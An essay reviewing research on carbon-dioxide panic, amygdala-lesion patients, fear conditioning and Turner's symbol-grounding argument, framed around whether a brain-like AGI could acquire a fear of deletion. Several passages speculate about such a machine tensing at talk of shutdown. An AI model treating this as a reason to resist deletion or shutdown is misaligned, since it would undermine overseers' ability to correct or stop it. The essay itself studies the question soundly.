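Unlike animals, people can report what carbon dioxide feels like. In *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation Induces Dose-Dependent and Age-Related Negative Affectivity*, Griez, Colasanti and colleagues (2007) recruited 64 healthy volunteers with no history of panic attacks. On four days, each volunteer took two deep breaths of air containing 0, 9, 17.5 or 35 per cent carbon dioxide. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which mixture was being used. For the next minute the volunteers repeatedly rated their "fear or discomfort" from 0 to 100, and they filled in a list of 13 panic symptoms before and after.

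The researchers counted a volunteer as a responder if the rating rose by at least 50 points and at least four symptoms got worse. Four volunteers met this standard after plain air, four after 9 per cent carbon dioxide, nine after 17.5 per cent and 24 after 35 per cent. Average ratings did not detectably differ between plain air and 9 per cent, but rose steeply above that. Volunteers over 38 gave lower ratings than younger ones, and ratings did not differ between men and women.

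The scale combined fear with discomfort, so a high rating could just mean the gas was unpleasant. Griez and colleagues therefore looked separately at symptoms that are harder to explain as physical discomfort. About half of the volunteers reported feelings of unreality or detachment, and about a quarter feared losing control or going crazy. Only 8 per cent reported more fear of dying. At least 19 of the 24 people who responded to the strongest mixture therefore seem not to have become more afraid of death. The researchers had assured them the gas was harmless, which may explain part of this. Even so, the alarm could go off in people who did not think they were about to die.

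Weaker mixtures can also have an effect if people breathe them for longer. Pinkney, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety*, gave 27 young adults 7.5 per cent carbon dioxide for 20 minutes. Their anxiety scores averaged 40, compared with 34 after plain air, and their heart rates were about five beats per minute higher. They blinked no harder at a sudden noise, and very slightly later. Frightening pictures make people blink harder and sooner, so the gas does not seem to have put them in the same state. The researchers suggest that sensations from inside the body took up attention that the startle response would otherwise have used.

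### Patients without a working amygdala

Much of what researchers know about this alarm in people comes from a woman called S.M. A rare genetic condition, Urbach-Wiethe disease, destroyed her amygdala on both sides of the brain. Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, tried to frighten her. S.M. had told them for years that she hated snakes, but in a pet shop she held one for more than three minutes and asked 15 times to touch larger ones that the staff had warned could bite. She rated her fear at no more than 2 out of 10. In a haunted house she walked ahead of a group of strangers, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters and startled one by poking it in the head. She rated her fear there at 0 throughout.

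Real danger did not frighten her either. Attackers had held her up at knifepoint and gunpoint, and she had nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She remembered being upset and angry, but not afraid. For three months she carried a small computer and used it to rate her emotions three times a day. She consistently gave "afraid" and "scared" the lowest possible rating, although she reported other emotions. She understood the concept of fear, since she remarked that most people would find the horror films frightening.

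Feinstein and colleagues predicted that threats from inside the body would be different from external ones, because those signals could reach the brainstem without passing through the amygdala. *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this prediction on S.M. and a pair of identical twins, A.M. and B.G., who have the same disease as her. Each woman took one breath of 35 per cent carbon dioxide. *Extreme fear experienced without the amygdala* (Jarrett, 2013) describes how S.M. groped for the mask within seconds and cried for help, and how her whole body went rigid. She later described the feeling as panic and the worst she had ever had. The twins panicked too. All three panicked again when the researchers repeated the test, but ordinary air had no effect on them.

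All three patients panicked, but only three of the 12 healthy participants did. If amygdala damage made no difference, and six of these 15 people were going to panic anyway, the chance that all three patients would be among the six is about 4 per cent. That is weak evidence that the damage made panic more likely, and weaker still because the twins share their genes. The evidence that panic does not require the amygdala is much stronger, because one clear case would be enough to show this.

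The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that many of the healthy participants began to sweat, and their hearts sped up, just before they inhaled the gas. The patients showed no such anticipation. Byrnes's theory would predict roughly this result, because it places the amygdala in the Learning Subsystem. The alarm still responded to its cue, but the patients had lost the part of the brain that responds to a forecast of that cue. A message announcing deletion is more like the sight of the mask than like the gas. However, the patients still had a cortex, including the insula, so their panic does not prove that hardwired circuits alone can produce panic.

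Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) later set off the alarm, or something close to it, without carbon dioxide. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, they injected the twins with isoproterenol, a drug that resembles adrenaline and makes the heart race. Both became anxious, but only B.G. panicked. She rated her breathlessness at 10 out of 10, while A.M. felt none. Four of 15 healthy women given the same dose also panicked. The difference between the twins fits the idea that air hunger contributes to panic, but two people are too few to establish it.

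The results from patients seem to contradict those from mice, in which the amygdala appeared essential to the fear. *The amygdala differentially regulates defensive behaviors evoked by CO2* (Taugher, Dlouhy and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to reconcile them. In 10 per cent carbon dioxide, mice with damaged amygdalas froze less than other mice, as the earlier work had suggested, but they also jumped frantically. Mice with intact amygdalas jumped only at 20 per cent. When the researchers also damaged the upper part of the PAG, the jumping at 10 per cent stopped. So in mice the amygdala promotes freezing and holds back the more violent attempt to escape, and a researcher who measured only freezing would have concluded that the damage had reduced fear. If the amygdala does the same in people, its loss would explain why all three patients panicked.

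### Klein's theory of false alarms

The alarm went off in all these experiments even though one or two breaths of the gas do a healthy person no lasting harm. The psychiatrist Donald Klein proposed in 1993 that many of the unexplained attacks in panic disorder are also false suffocation alarms, in which the brain's monitor wrongly registers a lack of usable air.

The main evidence is that people with panic disorder react to less carbon dioxide than other people do. Ziemann and colleagues note that breathing 5 per cent carbon dioxide provokes panic attacks in these patients but rarely in others. Améndola and Weary cite studies in which a single breath of 35 per cent caused panic in 43 to 94 per cent of patients, depending on the type of panic disorder. Griez and colleagues add that close relatives of patients tend to be more sensitive too, while people with generalised anxiety, obsessive-compulsive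 disorder or major depression are not. Patients with panic disorder also sigh more and have more pauses in their breathing, even during sleep. An early hint came from the First World War, when some soldiers panicked and pulled off their gas masks, which had made them rebreathe their own carbon dioxide.

Kinkead and colleagues think the theory has held up well after 30 years. Their research suggests how an alarm could become oversensitive. They separated newborn rats from their mothers for three hours a day. When exposed to 5 per cent carbon dioxide as adults, the females increased their breathing by 60 to 80 per cent more than other females did, while the males were unaffected. This resembles panic disorder, which is two to three times as common in women, although the rats' breathing is only an indirect measure of panic. The results also suggest that early experience can change how sensitive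 an innate alarm is without changing what it detects.

Critics argue that panic attacks come from how patients interpret their sensations. Breathing too hard removes too much carbon dioxide, which can cause headaches and chest discomfort. A person who mistakes these for signs of a heart attack becomes more frightened and breathes even harder. In 1989 the psychologist William Sanderson and colleagues gave 20 patients with panic disorder air containing 5.5 per cent carbon dioxide, and told them they could reduce the gas by turning a dial whenever a light was on. The dial did nothing, and the light came on for only half of them. Eight of the ten patients who saw no light panicked, compared with two of the ten who believed they had control.

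The isoproterenol experiment is another problem for Klein's theory, because the drug caused panic without a rise in carbon dioxide. The theory fits both findings if the suffocation monitor is one of several routes to panic and if beliefs can raise or lower its threshold. Those conditions make the theory less distinctive but more plausible. Sanderson's result also matters for a machine, because it shows that a learned belief can strongly affect the response to an innate cue, though not that a belief could replace the cue.

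### Danger without the cue

The opposite error, in which the alarm stays silent during real suffocation, is more dangerous. An inert gas such as nitrogen can displace the oxygen in an enclosed workspace while the lungs keep removing carbon dioxide normally, so carbon dioxide doesn't build up and trigger the alarm. The body's sensors for low oxygen don't give a dependable warning. The US Chemical Safety Board counted 85 nitrogen asphyxiation incidents in the United States between 1992 and 2002, which killed 80 people and injured 50. Some of the victims had gone in to rescue a colleague.

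There was probably little selection pressure against this error. In a burrow or with a blocked airway, oxygen runs low as carbon dioxide builds up, so detecting carbon dioxide also detects low oxygen. Industrial safety engineers could not rely on that correlation, so they use meters that measure oxygen itself. The designers of a machine could likewise copy a biological cue or measure the danger more directly, if they knew what the danger was.

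Congenital central hypoventilation syndrome is a rare disorder that usually results from a mutation in PHOX2B, a gene that the retrotrapezoid nucleus needs to develop. People with the syndrome breathe too little, especially when asleep, and the resulting rise in carbon dioxide does not make them breathe enough or give them the usual air hunger. They need a ventilator at night, and some need one during the day too. Doctors warn families to supervise affected children closely around water, because a child swimming below the surface may not feel the need to come up.

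These patients are almost the reverse of S.M., who could know that a knife was dangerous without fearing it but panicked when carbon dioxide rose. Knowing what suffocation is and that it kills does not give an adult with the syndrome the missing urge to breathe. A brain-like AGI might similarly understand what deletion means without having any alarm that responds to it. This is only an analogy, since the syndrome affects a reflex and not a response to language.

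Even a healthy sensor may have no effect if another part of the brain suppresses the response. Kinkead and colleagues describe patients who stopped breathing while surgeons electrically stimulated parts of the amygdala. The patients didn't notice that they had stopped or report feeling short of breath. Few patients have had this kind of stimulation, but the finding is consistent with the evidence from S.M. and the mice that the amygdala can suppress the suffocation alarm as well as contribute to it.

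### The breaking point of a held breath

Anyone can choose to hold their breath, but very few people can do it until they lose consciousness. As they hold it, carbon dioxide rises and oxygen falls. The diaphragm, the main breathing muscle, begins to contract involuntarily, and the discomfort grows until they inhale. Most untrained adults reach this breaking point within a minute or two, while they still have enough oxygen to stay conscious. The alarm makes them inhale even if they wanted to last longer and knew they could do so safely.

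The breaking point depends on more than the gases in the blood. In 1954 the physiologist Ward Fowler asked volunteers to hold their breath for as long as they could, then take a few breaths of a gas mixture that would not restore their oxygen or remove their carbon dioxide. They felt immediate relief and could hold their breath again. The movement of the lungs and chest had apparently reduced the urge to breathe, although their blood gases had not improved.

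The alarm can also come too late. Swimmers who breathe hard before going underwater remove carbon dioxide, which delays the urge to breathe, but store little extra oxygen. Some lose consciousness before the urge is strong enough to make them surface, so lifesaving organisations warn against the practice.

Experiments on rats show how the alarm competes with another goal. Améndola and Weary describe a test in which rats could eat sweet food only by staying in a chamber that contained carbon dioxide. At concentrations up to 10 per cent they stayed for most of the test, although at 10 per cent they stopped eating about 20 seconds sooner than at 5 per cent. At 15 per cent they typically left after 46 seconds, and at 20 per cent after five seconds. Even rats that had not eaten for 24 hours left before the gas impaired their movement. In a version where the concentration rose gradually, rats left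 at about 11 per cent on average, but after a dose of the sedative midazolam they stayed until about 16 per cent.

So the suffocation alarm makes continuing an activity more and more aversive, but it doesn't immediately cancel every other goal. A strong enough reward, a sedative or, in people, long training can delay giving up. A brain-like AGI with this kind of alarm could know that the cue was harmless and still abandon what it was doing once the signal became strong enough.

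## How learning attaches an alarm to things never sensed

A person who is told that there is a large spider on the wall behind them will probably tense up before turning round. No image, smell or touch of the spider has yet reached a hardwired detector. The same warning in an unfamiliar language would have no effect, so the alarm must have responded to the meaning of the words rather than their sound.

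Byrnes discusses this example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), where he assumes that the brainstem has a crude hardwired detector for skittering spiders. It may not have one, since the evidence for an innate fear is weak even for snakes. But his explanation requires only some hardwired response to learn from, such as the startle when something small runs across the skin. A learned predictor then attaches that response to thoughts and words.

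### Context, forecast and ground truth

*The short-term predictor* (revised 2026), an earlier essay by Byrnes, gives the example of a golfer who hears someone shout "Fore!" and half a second later is hit in the face by a ball. After this has happened a few times, the golfer flinches at the shout.

The circuit that learns to flinch receives context, meaning any information that might be relevant, such as the sound of a shout, the sight of someone swinging a club, or the knowledge that a game is under way. It sends a prediction of the blow to the hardwired circuit for flinching. A moment later it receives the ground truth, a signal from the innate detector showing whether a blow landed. In the simplest version, the learning circuit strengthens the connections to its output from context signals that tend to be active about 0.3 seconds before the blow.

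This works even though genes cannot encode in advance where the cortex will store a concept. They only have to specify where the forecast goes and where the ground truth comes from, and both connections are to hardwired circuits. The context signals don't need labels, because learning finds the useful ones.

A hardwired detector for fast-growing shapes works from birth, whereas the predictor usually can't learn until the golfer has been hit. But the predictor can learn about dangers that no ancestor ever met, such as the low ceiling of one particular cave. It also learns faster than it would by trial and error, because the ground truth indicates what the output should have been, rather than only that something went wrong, as a punishment would.

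A reader of the essay suggested that evolution might set some of the predictor's connections in advance, so that it works a little from birth. Byrnes doubts that this happens in people, but thinks the rest of his account would still hold if it did.

### The update rule

Byrnes does not commit himself to an exact equation, and real circuits are probably more complicated than any simple one. The standard rule for this kind of learning is:

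forecast = sum of (weight × input)

change in weight = learning rate × (ground truth − forecast) × input

An input is 1 when a context signal is active and 0 otherwise. Its weight is the strength of its connection to the output. The error is the difference between the ground truth and the forecast, and the learning rate sets how much of the error the predictor corrects each time.

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published essentially the same rule in 1972 as a model of conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a tone precedes a shock. Suppose that a warning is the only active input, its weight starts at zero, pain counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.3. Pain follows the warning three times, and then the warning comes alone three times:

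| Trial | Ground truth | Forecast before | Error | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.66 | −0.66 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.46 | −0.46 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.23 |

Learning is greatest at the first pairing because the pain is a complete surprise. A second warning added after the first is well established gains little weight, because the pain is by then mostly expected. If a light joins the original warning on a fourth painful trial, the error is only 0.34, so the light gains a weight of about 0.10 instead of the 0.30 it would have gained by itself.

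Psychologists call the fading in the last three rows extinction. Some of the original learning survives extinction, although the rule treats it as unlearning. In *The human amygdala in threat learning and extinction*, Meijer, Carpino and colleagues (2026) showed 50 healthy adults pictures of snakes, some of which came with a mild electric shock half the time. The volunteers' palms soon sweated more at those pictures, and the difference disappeared after a series of trials without shocks. Then the researchers gave three unexpected shocks while a white circle was on the screen, and the response to the snakes came back.

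The experiment mainly tested what the amygdala contributes. While the volunteers learned about one pair of snakes, the researchers aimed pulses of ultrasound at the amygdala in 25 of them and at the hippocampus in the other 25. For another pair of snakes, they played only a matching sound. Ultrasound on the amygdala slowed the early part of learning (Cohen's d = 0.60). It also made the learned response fade sooner afterwards (d = 0.56), although the ultrasound had stopped by then. Cohen's d is a difference divided by its spread across people, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Ultrasound on the hippocampus had neither effect.

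Meijer and colleagues fitted the Rescorla-Wagner model to the sweating responses and found that the amygdala group had a lower learning rate than the hippocampus group while shocks were coming, and a higher one after they stopped. They conclude that a normal amygdala makes people learn threats fast and forget them slowly. If so, a single learning rate like the one in the table is too simple. The researchers had expected the largest effect late in learning rather than early, so the timing needs replication. The volunteers with ultrasound on the amygdala eventually learned, which suggests either that the ultrasound only weakened the amygdala or that other regions can learn the same forecast. Byrnes allows for several predictors of one signal in different parts of the brain.

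Permanent damage can have a larger effect. A patient known as S.P., whose amygdala was damaged on both sides, saw a blue square that came with a mild shock. Healthy people begin to sweat at the square after a few pairings, but S.P. never did. Her skin reacted normally to the shock, and she explained that she had known almost from the start that the square meant a shock. On Byrnes's theory, her alarm and her knowledge were both intact, but she lacked the predictor that would have connected them.

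### When the forecast becomes the response

The table assumes that the predictor receives a ground truth of zero whenever no pain arrives. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning* (revised 2024), Byrnes argues that it often doesn't. Most of the time, he thinks, the Steering Subsystem has no strong evidence either way, so it carries out whatever response the predictor forecasts. The person tenses at the word "spider" because the forecast alone is enough to cause the tension.

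In this defer mode, the response that occurs is also the predictor's training signal. If the forecast is 0.66, the response is also 0.66, so the error is zero and no weight changes. A false forecast can therefore continue for as long as the person's situation and thoughts stay the same.

The Steering Subsystem can also override the predictor. When a hardwired circuit receives direct evidence, it sets the response regardless of the forecast, and the difference between the response and the forecast corrects the predictor. In Byrnes's digestion example, the circuit increases enzyme production if food arrives and there are too few enzymes, and stops production if the body has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has come. After enough experience, the upward and downward corrections should balance.

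Byrnes applies this to a story told by the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights at school but wanted to join the stage crew. A teacher had him climb a 12-foot ladder and stay at the top until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly vanished and did not come back. Byrnes suggests that Burns's predictor kept forecasting danger and his body kept responding, so there was no error to learn from. In his account, a hardwired circuit eventually cut off the draining response, which created a large error, and the predictor changed. The sudden end fits this account better than the steady decline in the table does, but the story is one man's memory, and Byrnes himself calls his interpretation "speculation piled on top of speculation".

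This account also suggests why avoidance makes fears persist. If someone never climbs a ladder, the hardwired circuit never has a chance to override the forecast.

New information can correct a forecast even without an override. Suppose the person turns round, sees a bare wall, and decides the spider was a false alarm. The forecast drops, and the predictor uses the new forecast as the ground truth for the previous one. Computer scientists call this temporal-difference learning. It can also make anything that reliably comes before a frightening thought slightly frightening.

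The predictor predicts only a fraction of a second ahead, but a thought that stays in mind can bridge a much longer gap. Byrnes describes feeling cold, deciding to fetch a sweater and walking upstairs for half a minute before putting it on. The idea of the sweater is still active when he feels warm, so a single update can link the idea to the warmth. The thought of a threat hours away could set off an alarm in a similar way, provided that the same thought was active when something bad happened before.

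In reinforcement learning, a forecast usually estimates the sum of all future rewards. Byrnes thinks the brain's predictors come closer to estimating the next ground truth, whenever it arrives. As evidence, he points out that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20. He adds that the choice between the two makes little difference to the overall theory.

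### What the alarm gets attached to

When a spider appears, thousands of other context signals are active too. A person may be daydreaming about dinner while standing in a dark corner next to a friend. If the predictor strengthened every active connection equally, the person would learn to fear dinner, corners and the friend.

Byrnes's answer relies partly on involuntary attention. The detector that triggers the alarm also turns the eyes and head towards the spider and pulls the person's thoughts away from dinner. By the time the predictor updates, the cortex is mostly representing the spider, so the predictor mostly learns to associate the alarm with the spider.

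He also proposes that the Steering Subsystem changes the learning rate from moment to moment. Someone reading about a character in a rage is thinking about rage, but their own body may be fairly calm. A predictor that learned from this moment would start to associate rage with calm. To prevent this, the Steering Subsystem could set the learning rate to zero whenever the reader is not attending to their own body. The predictor would still make forecasts, but it would not learn from its errors.

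A predictor with this restriction would learn which of the brain's concepts accompany the person's own racing heart. Byrnes compares it to a linear probe, a simple program that AI researchers train to find where a neural network represents a concept. The predictor could then respond when the same concept became active for another reason, such as imagining a plan or seeing that someone else was frightened. Byrnes is less sure of these proposals than of the basic predictor, and he does not know which brain pathways would implement them.

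In an exchange that Byrnes posted below the essay, a critic objected that attention isn't selective enough. If a spider lands on a friend in a dark basement, a person might become more afraid of spiders and perhaps of dark corners, but not of the friend. If it lands on an old exercise bike, the person doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes. Yet in both cases the person must have been paying attention to what the spider landed on.

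Byrnes first replied that attention moves about ten times a second, so we have fewer things in mind at once than it seems. When the critic pressed the examples, Byrnes accepted that the predictor learns something about the bike, but argued that the effect is too weak to notice. The update rule shows how the effect could be this weak. With a learning rate of 0.1, one fright adds 0.1 to each of the weights for the bike, the basement and the dim light. The same bike in the same dim basement then produces a forecast of 0.3, but another bike in a bright gym produces only 0.1, and a few uneventful visits to the gym would shrink that further. If spiders jumped out of five bikes in five different places, the fear of bikes would become obvious.

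This defence is reasonable, and it fits the way rats come to fear the box where they were shocked. But it makes the theory harder to test, because it predicts many small fears that nobody reports. An experimenter would have to look for them in measurements such as sweating.

### Fear from words alone

Experiments confirm that a person's alarm can respond to something that has never hurt them. In 2004, Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps compared three ways of learning to fear a picture of a face. Some volunteers received shocks along with the picture, some watched another person receive them, and some only heard from the experimenter that shocks would come. All three groups later sweated more at the face linked to shocks than at a safe one.

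When the researchers flashed the face too briefly for anyone to notice it, volunteers who had received or watched the shocks still responded, but those who had only heard about them did not. A verbal warning therefore seems to attach the alarm to a situation the listener understands rather than to the picture itself. In a related 2012 experiment, volunteers who had only heard about a threat pressed a button to avoid it as often as those who had learned about it from experience.

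Words can also switch off a learned response. In one experiment in *Model‐Free and Model‐Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning* (2026), volunteers learned that one stimulus came with a shock and another did not. The researchers then removed the electrode and told them there would be no more shocks. On the next trial, the volunteers no longer sweated detectably more at the stimulus that had come with a shock than at the other one.

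The researchers also measured fear by how hard the volunteers blinked at a sudden noise. The difference in blink strength between the two stimuli fell from an effect size of 0.45 to 0.02, although the statistical test for a change between the phases was inconclusive. The volunteers still startled more during the formerly threatening stimulus than when the noise came alone. When the researchers put the electrode back on, responses to both stimuli rose sharply.

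In the table, one trial without pain lowers the forecast only from 0.66 to 0.46, so the basic rule does not explain a drop this fast. The rule could explain it if the context includes beliefs. "The shape, with no electrode on my wrist" is a different thought from "the shape, with the electrode on", and the predictor may have learned to respond only to the second. The response returned with the electrode, which fits this explanation. In earlier experiments, however, learned fear of snake and spider pictures persisted after the same treatment, while fear of angry faces disappeared.

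### Fear from watching someone else

People can also learn from another person's pain. In *Resolving temporal threat uncertainty by observational learning*, Knobloch, Jansen and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers films of a man receiving painful heat on his arm while a slider moved along one of three bars. He showed pain as the slider crossed a coloured section on one bar, at random times on another, and never on the third. Nobody explained the rules to the volunteers.

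Afterwards the volunteers watched the bars by themselves and rated how strongly they would expect pain, from −100 (certainly none) to 100 (certain). In the first experiment, with 20 people, ratings rose by an average of 117 points on the predictable bar and 48 points on the painless bar from 2.5 seconds before the coloured section to the middle of it (effect size 0.89). In the second, with 23 people, the rises were 83 and 24 points (effect size 0.93). The second group had given the two bars similar ratings before watching the films.

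For comparison, *Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer after human threat conditioning* reports an effect size of 0.67 for sweating in people who received the shocks themselves, and cites a range of 0.65 to 0.9 from earlier work. The figures are similar in size but measure different things. The first group in Knobloch and colleagues' study wore no heating device and knew that no pain would come, so their ratings were predictions about a hypothetical situation, not evidence of an alarm. The second group wore a cuff they thought might hurt a little. Brain scans showed more activity in their amygdala and insula when the man was in pain than when he was not, so his pain may have supplied something like a ground truth.

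In *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*, Albert, Benke and Melzig (2026) measured bodily responses as well as expectations. They divided 74 people into three groups. Two groups watched a film in which a man saw a series of blue squares and yellow circles, and struggled to breathe during most appearances of one shape. In one version he looked frightened and moved his hand to his throat, and in the other he stayed calm. The third group saw the shapes on a screen in front of an empty chair.

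Both groups who had watched the man learned which shape meant breathlessness, and they startled more at a sudden noise during that shape than during the safe one. The empty-chair group did not. But the difference came from weaker startles during the safe shape, since startles during the threatening shape were no stronger than in the pauses between trials. The volunteers may therefore have learned when to relax more than when to be afraid. Sweating did not differ between the shapes, although it had in earlier experiments where volunteers watched someone receive shocks.

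Albert and colleagues then made everyone breathe through a resistance whenever the threatening shape appeared. All three groups learned to fear it. In a comparison of just the two groups who had watched the man, only those who had seen him frightened startled more at the threatening shape than at the safe one. This is weak evidence that seeing another person's fear prepares an observer to learn the same fear, because the comparison was exploratory and only just statistically significant, and the analysis of all three groups found no such difference.

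People may also learn less from second-hand distress because the body gets used to it. *Fear Conditioning With Film Clip and Electric Shock Unconditioned Stimuli* (2025) compared disturbing film clips with the same kind of clips accompanied by a shock. In its first experiment, volunteers rated the films as more intense and less pleasant than the shock, but they sweated less at the films alone than at the films with a shock, and their response to the films alone faded faster with repetition.

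### From one tone to a whole category

A learned fear usually spreads to things that resemble the one that caused it. *Fear Generalization in Humans* (Dymond, Dunsmoor and colleagues, 2015) reviews experiments on this, beginning with a 1937 study in which volunteers received a shock with one of four tones. They also sweated at the other three tones, but less at those that differed more from the original. In later experiments with rings of different sizes, healthy people's fear extended to rings one step away from the dangerous size, while that of people with panic disorder extended up to three steps.

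*Anxiety sensitivity and intolerance of uncertainty track distinct neurobehavioral dimensions of avoidance* (2026) found that people's estimates of the risk of a shock declined gradually, and that activity in the insula and part of the prefrontal cortex declined in the same way. According to *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* (2026), such a decline can occur because people mistake one stimulus for another, or because they see the difference but still expect similar things to have similar results. Only the second cause could carry a fear from a physical object to a sentence, since nobody would confuse the two.

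In some experiments, physical resemblance can explain almost none of the spread of fear. In one that Dymond and colleagues describe, volunteers saw pictures of animals and tools, each only once. Half the volunteers got shocks only with animals, and the other half only with tools. They soon expected a shock, and sweated more, when they saw new pictures from the category paired with shocks. In another experiment, people who got shocks with typical mammals, such as horses and cows, also responded to unusual ones, such as armadillos and otters, but people who got shocks with the unusual mammals did not respond to the typical ones. The spread of fear seems to follow the way people reason about categories.

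Fear can also spread between words with related meanings. Boyle, Roche and colleagues gave people shocks with the word "broth" and none with the word "assist", then taught them to cancel the shock by pressing the space bar. When "soup" appeared, the volunteers expected a shock, sweated more and pressed the bar, although "soup" had never come with a shock, and they did not do this for "help". Similar older studies had given less consistent results, and the effect often appeared only in people who could state the rule.

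The update rule can explain this if "broth" and "soup" activate overlapping sets of concepts. Suppose "broth" activates ten concepts that contribute equally to a learned forecast of 0.66, and "soup" activates six of them. The forecast for "soup" would then be about 0.40, without any connection having to form between the alarm and the word "soup" itself.

However, the volunteers who pressed the bar more did not sweat more. For the related words, avoidance was instead associated with expecting a shock. A person can evidently avoid something because they have worked out that it is dangerous, with little contribution from an alarm. The same could be true of a machine that avoided a threat it had only read about.

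People can learn to fear a meaningless symbol that was never paired with a shock. Vervoort and colleagues taught volunteers to treat four arbitrary drawings as belonging together, then paired one of them with a shock. The volunteers came to fear other drawings in the set. When the researchers repeatedly showed the paired drawing without a shock, the fear of the others faded too. Repeatedly showing one of the other drawings did not reduce the fear of the paired one, so removing an indirectly learned fear may not weaken the fear it came from.

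### What a predictor cannot learn

In all these experiments, the ground truth came from a shock, breathlessness, or the sight of someone else's pain. Even the volunteers who had only heard about a shock had felt pain before. A predictor can learn to set off an existing alarm in response to a new trigger, but it has nothing to predict if its ground truth never arrives. The concept of death is a difficult case because nobody learns from having died. A brain-like AGI could learn to tense at a sentence about shutdown only if related thoughts had occurred together with something that its hardwired detectors responded to.

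A predictor's learned associations can also become wrong, because its weights are tied to particular neurons rather than to the concepts those neurons represent. If the cortex later reorganises its concepts, the same neurons may come to represent something slightly different but will still trigger the alarm. Regular ground truth would correct this error, but it would persist if the predictor rarely received ground truth or had stopped learning.

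Byrnes sketches a predictor of this kind to explain why goslings follow the first suitable object they see, usually their mother. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude hardwired detector would train the predictor to recognise the object, and then the predictor would stop learning for good. A reader pointed out that the goose's concepts keep changing, so the predictor should become less accurate, and that the problem would be worse in an AGI that learned quickly.

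Byrnes thinks this is possible but may not matter much in brains. Adults can recall and understand memories from decades earlier, which suggests that concepts stay fairly stable after early childhood. He also notes that new learning overwrites old learning more readily in artificial neural networks than in brains, so a machine's concepts might be less stable. A predictor might adjust to changing concepts by treating its own confident forecasts as ground truth, but Byrnes suspects it might gradually start responding to meaningless patterns instead.

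## Whether a fear of death itself can be hardwired

Many people say that the thought of death frightens them, though nobody can learn this fear by dying. Perhaps the fear is innate. If genes can build a circuit that responds to the idea of death with fear, engineers who copied mammalian drives into a machine might also copy a circuit that responds to the idea of deletion in the same way.

### Turner's argument

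In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that genes cannot hardwire a fear of death itself because of the symbol grounding problem. He assumes that people learn the concept of death during their lives, probably in the cortex, and that the cortex's fine wiring is random at first. On these assumptions, the genes contain no information about which neurons will come to represent death. Even the general area that handles language differs between people, and people blind from birth use large parts of the cortex differently from sighted people. Turner concludes that the genes cannot specify a circuit that fires only when a person thinks about death.

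Circuits that respond to sensory input, such as the looming alarm, don't present this difficulty. Turner gives the example of a hardwired circuit that uses signals from the retina to respond to a cute face.

Turner accepts that genes influence what people fear, since genes determine how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding. He denies only that genes connect the idea of death directly to fear. He applies the same reasoning to thoughts about family, status, power and being cheated. If he is right, much of human motivation must come from fairly simple hardwired circuits combined with learning.

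He compares the genes to engineers who want an AI to value trees. Before training, they cannot write code that counts the trees in the AI's model of the world, because they don't know how the network will represent a tree. Turner says that at least one of three things must be true:

1. Engineers can solve this problem, and evolution already has.
2. Evolution solved it in a way that engineers cannot copy.
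3. Genes cannot refer directly to the vast majority of interesting human concepts.

He thinks the third is by far the most likely. At first he gave less than a 4 per cent chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 8 per cent. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3 per cent. None of these figures is specific to death.

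The last revision came partly from the psychologist Daniel Lehrman's criticism of Konrad Lorenz in the 1950s for treating pecking in chicks as innate. Lehrman cited research that traced pecking to movements the chick makes inside the egg. This is weak support for Turner, because pecking can develop from those movements and still appear reliably in every normal chick.

The claim that concepts have no predictable location is more convincing for individual neurons than for whole regions. A patch on the underside of the left hemisphere responds to written words, and it is in nearly the same place in readers of different languages, although writing is too recent for evolution to have prepared a place for it. In 2011 Lior Reich and colleagues reported that the same patch responds when people blind from birth read Braille. But genes that connected a whole region to the fear circuits would make people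 afraid of many things besides death, because each square millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons. Byrnes thinks most people's concept of death may well involve the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even to the millimetre, but not the same neurons.

One commenter on Turner's argument suggested that genes could pick out the concept of death without encoding its location in the brain. They might specify a few conditions, such as that death follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves others unable to act. The mature brain would then attach fear to whichever neurons best matched these conditions. Turner agreed that this was possible in principle but thought it unlikely to work, because many of the conditions are themselves abstract concepts that the genes would also have to locate. Another critic argued that if aversion to death were built in, children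 would become averse to it as soon as they learned the concept.

Turner's argument applies less strongly to engineers than to genes. Engineers can pause a trained network, search it for a concept of deletion and connect an alarm to whatever they find. Copying the hardwired part of a mammal's brain would not alone create that connection.

### Adaptations that need no concept

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that Turner's reasoning was an argument from failure of imagination. Biologists can't fully explain how genes build a hand or an immune system either, but genes evidently do. In Miller's view, genes only have to guide development so that a useful response reliably appears in an environment like the ancestral one, and they don't have to locate anything in the adult brain to do this.

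Miller gives the example of jumping spiders, whose extra, backward-facing eyes detect predators. Many prey animals have eyes on the sides of the head, which widens their view. Miller is willing to say that such anatomy encodes a fear of death, as does every adaptation against starvation, infection and attack. In this sense, mammals have a hardwired fear of death, and the looming and suffocation alarms are part of it.

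Turner agreed that evolution has made people afraid in situations where they are likely to die, but he was asking about a circuit that responds to the thought of death. The two differ when a danger has no direct sensory cue. Turner imagined frogs that learn to recognise a deadly undercurrent, although they can't directly sense any difference between it and harmless water. Evolution might never give them an innate aversion to it, and biologists would probably not notice, because they would be studying the many dangers against which frogs do have defences.

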